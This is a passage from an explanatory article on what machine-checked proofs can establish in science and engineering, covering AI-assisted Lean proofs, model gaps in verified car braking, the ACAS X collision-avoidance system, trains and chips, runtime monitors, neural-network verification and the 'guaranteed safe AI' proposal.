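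They tried this on four small problems with two agents. Both agents reached a correct answer with an accepted proof every time. The table shows how many lines of each proof the scientist had to read:

| Problem | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the next ball from a box | 23 of 363 | 24 of 289 |
| Number of fish in a lake | 97 of 428 | 39 of 207 |
| When to add salt to heating water | 41 of 329 | 27 of 273 |
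| How fast coffee cools | 25 of 115 | 16 of 273 |

Overall, the scientist read about an eighth of the lines. That is much less reading, but these are textbook problems, the lake was a simulation, and some answers went back to the scientist five or six times. The lines are also in Lean, which few scientists can read.

Those few lines can decide the answer. In the first problem, someone has drawn ten black balls from a box of 50. In similar boxes, the fraction of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. To predict the next ball, the agent has to assume more about how the boxes vary. If the fractions are spread smoothly around 0.75 in a beta-binomial distribution, the next ball has about an 82% chance of being black. But suppose 14% of the boxes contain only black balls and the others contain 35 or 36 black balls. The average and standard deviation are practically the same,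 but the chance is about 96%. Lean would accept a correct proof of either answer, so the scientist has to know which assumption about the boxes is more realistic.

Medvedev and colleagues also explain why more data can't remove the need for such choices. Lean derives conclusions from premises, whereas scientists usually start with observations and look for a theory that would predict them. A hundred measurements of gas on a surface might all lie close to the Langmuir curve, but infinitely many other curves pass just as close to them. Lean therefore can't prove the Langmuir model from the measurements, though it can prove that the model implies the curve. If given an assumption about how measurement errors behave, it could prove that one model is more probable than another, but a scientist would have to defend that assumption.

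Mistakes can also happen between the data and the analysis. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) gives the example of a statistical script that uses a different subset of the data than its accompanying paper describes. If a medical study claims to cover all patients but the script leaves out those who dropped out early, the result may be correct for the remaining patients but misleading about the treatment.

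### Which fields have the most to gain

How much formal proof can improve a field depends on how many of its errors are in derivations. If 100 papers in a field are wrong, ten of them because of a faulty derivation, perfect proof checking would catch those ten and miss the other 90. In a purely theoretical field, it might catch nearly all the wrong papers.

The cases above don't provide such a figure for any field, because researchers formalized papers that interested them or that looked easy. They could instead formalize the main results of 100 randomly chosen theoretical papers from one field and count how many fail. AI may soon make this practical, though experts would have to confirm that each failure came from the paper and not from the formalization. For experimental fields, researchers could sort a sample of corrections and retractions by whether the fault was in the derivation, the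 data, the study design or the interpretation.

Even without these figures, theoretical fields very probably have more to gain. Krippendorf and colleagues expect the first benefits in areas with long or disputed derivations, such as quantum field theory and quantum information. They also want proofs that cover a whole class of theories. A physicist can test a thousand candidate models of dark matter on a computer without learning anything certain about the next one, but a proof could rule out every model that meets a given set of conditions.

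They expect less from fields that rely on fitting formulas to measurements, although formalization could still make researchers state how large an error each approximation allows. In history, they think it could even do more harm than good, because a formal proof would make an argument look better supported than it is. Experimental science faces a similar risk if readers take "verified in Lean" to mean that someone has confirmed the result in the laboratory.

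## What a machine-checked proof can establish in engineering

A self-driving car, an aircraft or a train combines software with physical motion, so a proof that it is safe needs a model of both. Engineers write the software and can know exactly what it does. But they don't control the weather, the road surface or other drivers, and their assumptions about these may be wrong. AI-written specifications have exposed bugs in a drone autopilot's code, but a drone with perfect code can still crash in a wind stronger than its designers assumed.

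### A car that brakes for an obstacle

The specification of such a machine has three parts: a program for the controller, differential equations for the motion, and a safety condition that must always hold. Suppose a car is driving at speed v straight towards a fixed obstacle d metres away. Braking reduces the speed by b metres per second every second. The controller decides at least once every ε seconds whether to keep the current speed or brake.

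```
assume:   b > 0, ε > 0, v ≥ 0 and v² ≤ 2·b·d

repeat any number of times:
  controller:  keep speed (a = 0), allowed only if v² ≤ 2·b·(d − v·ε)
               or brake (a = −b)
  motion:      d′ = −v and v′ = a, for at most ε seconds, while v ≥ 0

prove:    d ≥ 0
```

Here d′ and v′ are the rates at which the distance and the speed change. The condition v ≥ 0 in the motion prevents a braking car from going backwards.

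A car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so v² ≤ 2·b·d means that it can still stop in time. To prove the theorem, we show that this inequality always holds. While the car brakes, v² and 2·b·d both fall at the rate 2·b·v, so the inequality stays true. If the car keeps its speed, it travels at most v·ε metres before the next decision, and the controller has already checked that the car could still stop after that. The inequality therefore holds however long the car drives. Since v² is never negative, d can't be negative either, so the car never passes the obstacle.

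A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² stops in 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If its controller makes a decision every tenth of a second, the vehicle travels 2 metres between decisions at that speed, so the controller maintains speed only while the obstacle is at least 42 metres away.

Suppose that it rains and the brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s². The car needs 400/6, or about 67 metres, to stop, but the controller still relies on 5 m/s² and may not brake until the obstacle is 40 metres away. In that case the car hits it at about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h). The theorem is still true, but it is about cars that brake at 5 m/s². This is the model gap, and rechecking the proof can't reveal it, just as no proof could show that the Langmuir model was wrong for an uneven surface.

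The theorem holds for any positive b, so the engineers could set b to 3 m/s². But on ice the car might slow at only 1 m/s² and would need 200 metres to stop. A controller that always allowed for ice would be safe in far more conditions, but it would brake much earlier than necessary on a dry road. To choose b, the engineers have to measure how tyres grip on real roads and decide how much unnecessary early braking to accept for the added safety.

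*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which concerns software for self-driving vehicles, includes proofs of both the safety condition and a second theorem, that some control strategy brings the vehicle to its target. The safety proof alone would not be useful, because a car that never moves also satisfies the condition. The project adapted older proofs but had to redo them from scratch because the current version of the prover no longer had several of the tactics they used.

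### Aircraft on a collision course

That prover, KeYmaera X, handles programs and differential equations together. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used it and its predecessor, KeYmaera, to analyse ACAS X, a system that the American aviation authority was developing to prevent aircraft collisions. ACAS X tells a pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) describe the results in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

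The safety condition for aircraft collision avoidance is that no other aircraft may come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The condition is short and nobody disputes it, but the proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive the geometric conditions automatically.

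The theorem rests on several assumptions about the flight:

- ACAS X knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn.
- The pilot follows the advice within a set delay, accelerating up or down at no less than a set rate.

Jeannin and colleagues admit that this limits the result, but argue that most aircraft fly straight most of the time.

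ACAS X takes its advice from a table of scores, which a computer calculated by weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of alarms. The table was too large to verify directly, so the team worked out a safe region for each piece of advice, meaning the positions and speeds from which following that advice prevents a near-collision. They proved these regions correct, then had a computer compare them with the advice at 648,591,384,375 points in the table.

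With a three-second pilot delay, the advice was outside its safe region at 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, although other advice would have been inside. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no available advice was provably safe, so it isn't the share of safe points.

In one counterexample, the two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and approaching each other at 180 feet per second. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, while the other is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass safely, because they would still be about 1,800 feet apart horizontally when they reached the same height after 12 seconds. But ACAS X tells the pilot not to climb. The pilot levels off, and the other aircraft comes down to almost the same height just as the two meet, with 67 feet between them. Jeannin and colleagues traced this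 mainly to a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers then set out to improve.

Many of the 15 billion cases are less alarming, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, while the 2015 comparison assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for a later correction and still reported between 31.6 million and 898.7 million counterexamples, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react. Some of these may also be harmless, since the safe regions are conservative. The developers had also found one of the faults independently by simulation.

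The theorem about the safe regions has a complete proof, but Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison with the table as a thorough test rather than a verification. They checked only the individual points in the table, while in flight ACAS X calculates its advice from several neighbouring points. They also left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is near.

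Later work removed some of the assumptions. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer treat the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may also manoeuvre, even in ways that make a collision more likely. They prove that under certain conditions the pilot can always avoid one. But they still have to limit how sharply the other aircraft can climb or descend, because no strategy can guarantee an escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft.

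People may also not behave as the model assumes. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after an older avoidance system and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. A theorem about pilots who follow the system's advice wouldn't cover a pilot who obeys air traffic control instead.

### Trains

Trains are easier to model than aircraft because they stay on their tracks and a signalling system limits how far they may go. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) reports that André Platzer and Jan-David Quesel used KeYmaera to verify the cooperation protocols of the European Train Control System. According to the survey *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020), they proved that trains following the protocols stay safe and can make progress.

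Even here, the model has to include the physical conditions. *Online Verification of Control Parameter Calculations in Communication Based Train Control System* (2011) objects that such proofs use a fixed model with rather few parameters, while a real train runs in an open environment. For example, a train's braking distance depends on its load and the state of the rails, which can both change during a journey. The paper proposes verifying the control calculations while the train is running.

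### Chips

Chip makers have used formal verification for decades, partly because the gap between the model and the chip is small. Engineers describe a chip's logic in a formal language, and software turns this description into a layout of transistors. The factory therefore makes the chip from the same design that the verifier checks.

Testing alone can't cover such a design. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. A formal tool can prove that the circuit is right for every pair. Mistakes are also expensive, because a company can't easily correct a chip it has already sold. In 1994 an error in the Pentium's division circuit cost Intel $475 million.

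Engineers often specify a chip with many assertions, which are small conditions on its signals. One might require that every request be answered within three clock cycles. Beg and colleagues cite AssertLLM, a system whose language models wrote such assertions with 89% correctness. An engineer would still have to find the wrong ones, but each assertion is short and concerns only a few signals.

Even for chips, a proof about the design doesn't guarantee that the physical chip will work. Dust can ruin part of a circuit during manufacture, and heat or radiation can make a working circuit fail, so manufacturers also test the finished chips. But they can make millions of copies under controlled conditions and measure how often the copies fail, which is much harder to do for encounters between aircraft.

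### Monitors that check the model

A machine can check during operation whether its surroundings still behave as the model predicts. The simplest monitor would watch the safety condition itself, but that is too late: once the car reaches the obstacle, braking is pointless. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a better method, which derives the checks from the verified model and proves them correct. It produces three kinds of monitor, which would work like this in the car:

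- A controller monitor compares each decision with those the verified model allows. If the software wants to keep a speed of 20 m/s when the obstacle is 41 metres away, the monitor makes the car brake instead.
- A model monitor compares the car's actual motion with the equations. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car should be 0.5 m/s slower. On the wet road it is only 0.3 m/s slower, so the monitor raises an alarm.
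- A prediction monitor considers what could happen before the next decision if the real motion differs from the model by up to a stated amount. If the car could become unsafe, it switches to a safe action early.

The controller monitor is especially useful if AI wrote the software, because nobody has to verify that software. The software can be as complicated as needed, provided that the monitor can override it in time and the safe action is safe.

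On the wet road, however, the model monitor detects the problem only after the car has started braking. By then the car is about 40 metres from the obstacle, needs 67 metres to stop, and is already braking as hard as it can, so the monitor has no safe action left. To prevent the crash, the engineers had to allow for weaker braking beforehand. If they had designed the controller and its safe action for 3 m/s², the car would have started braking almost 70 metres away and stopped in time, though it would still have crashed on ice.

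Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge this limit, remarking in a footnote that "there will never quite be a perfect model" of a physical system. Their guarantee requires a bound on how far reality can differ from the model, which someone has to justify by measurement. Without such a bound, a monitor can still detect many deviations and react as early as possible, but it can't guarantee safety.

How much a monitor can do also depends on the machine. A train can usually stop and wait, but an aircraft has to keep flying. For ACAS X, Jeannin and colleagues suggested checking each piece of advice against the safe regions in flight and replacing it if necessary. That works only if safe advice still exists. Even when an alarm comes too late to help, engineers can use it to improve the model, and frequent alarms are a sign that the model is poor.

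Monitors are programs too, so they could have bugs. A system called VeriPhy turns a verified model into a controller program with verified monitors. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a page on the project, VeriPhy's developers also built a verified checker for proofs exported from KeYmaera X, so that users have less software to trust. This closes most of the gap between the controller in the model and the program that runs. A sensor that mismeasures the distance to the obstacle could still cause a crash.

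### Neural networks

A neural network can have millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it will drive safely. One solution is to prove which driving decisions are safe and restrict the network to those. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) reports proofs for a car that shares a road with another vehicle, including one about a model of the car with a neural controller. KeYmaera X took less than two minutes for each proof listed, not counting the time people spent preparing them.

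Engineers can also prove some properties of the network itself. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, present a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean. One of the methods it supports is interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values that each part of a network can produce. Suppose one part computes

```
y = 2·x₁ − x₂     with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1
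                  and  x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6
```

The smallest possible y is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the largest is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. The tool uses this range to calculate the ranges in the next layer, and so on to the output. If the score for "brake" is always higher than the score for "keep speed", the network will brake for all of the infinitely many inputs in the starting ranges.

The ranges can be wider than necessary. If two parts of a network both copy x₁ and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but the method treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Because of this, a proof may fail even though the property is true. TorchLean also supports methods that track how each value depends on the inputs, which usually gives narrower ranges.

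Another gap is that proofs often use exact numbers, while computers round them. TorchLean can represent both exact and rounded arithmetic. When it runs a network on a graphics chip, it marks where the computation leaves Lean, so users can see which part they have to trust.

With such tools, engineers can prove that a network brakes whenever the measured distance is below a given limit. They can also prove that changing every pixel of a particular photograph very slightly doesn't change how the network classifies it. But they can't formally state that the network recognizes pedestrians, because nobody has a formula that picks out the images with a pedestrian in them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the similar example of a physicist, who could typically program a way to steer a rocket but not the way they recognize their own mother.

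If "pedestrian" were defined by a large collection of labelled photographs, a proof about those photographs would not cover a person in an unusual costume or half hidden behind a van. Proving that small changes to a picture don't change the network's answer doesn't help either, because if the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, the proof may show that it makes the same mistake for every slightly altered version of the picture.

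Engineers can still limit how much depends on the network. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a German project on autonomous trains that formally analysed the steering system and added a separate program to check the AI's perception during operation. The project tried this on the detection of railway signals, using simulations that combined the formal model with the real AI and the real checker. Signals are a good starting point because railways standardize their shapes and colours, whereas pedestrians vary widely in appearance.

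### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general. A system would need a world model describing how its actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification stating which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to show that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee would be quantitative, so it could be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

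In the braking example, the equations are the world model, d ≥ 0 is the specification, and KeYmaera X could be the verifier. Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone could build an adequate world model for a system that gives medical advice or runs a company, because the system's effects depend on biology and people's decisions. *The Singapore Consensus* lists formal world models as a research priority, but says that sound ones "remain challenging to construct".

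Under the proposal, the world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the use of the system require. Where the details are uncertain, the model should allow for more possibilities than can really occur. For example, a model for the car can leave out the colour of the obstacle and allow for any braking strength between 3 and 5 m/s² instead of predicting the exact value.

This is a good answer for machines with a narrow task, but less convincing for an AI that talks to millions of people. If the model allows for everything those people might do in response, some of it will be harmful, and the verifier won't be able to prove much. If the model leaves out the harmful actions, the guarantee depends on a guess about human behaviour. Cleaveland and colleagues faced a simple version of this choice when they had to limit how sharply the other aircraft could manoeuvre, but they could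 base the limit on what aircraft can physically do.

AI might learn the world model instead of having people write it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that a verifier can analyse, and should correct those models as they gain experience. It cites earlier research in which agents learned models with a measurable error. But if a car has learned only on dry roads, its model may have a very small measured error and still be wrong about how the car will brake in the rain.
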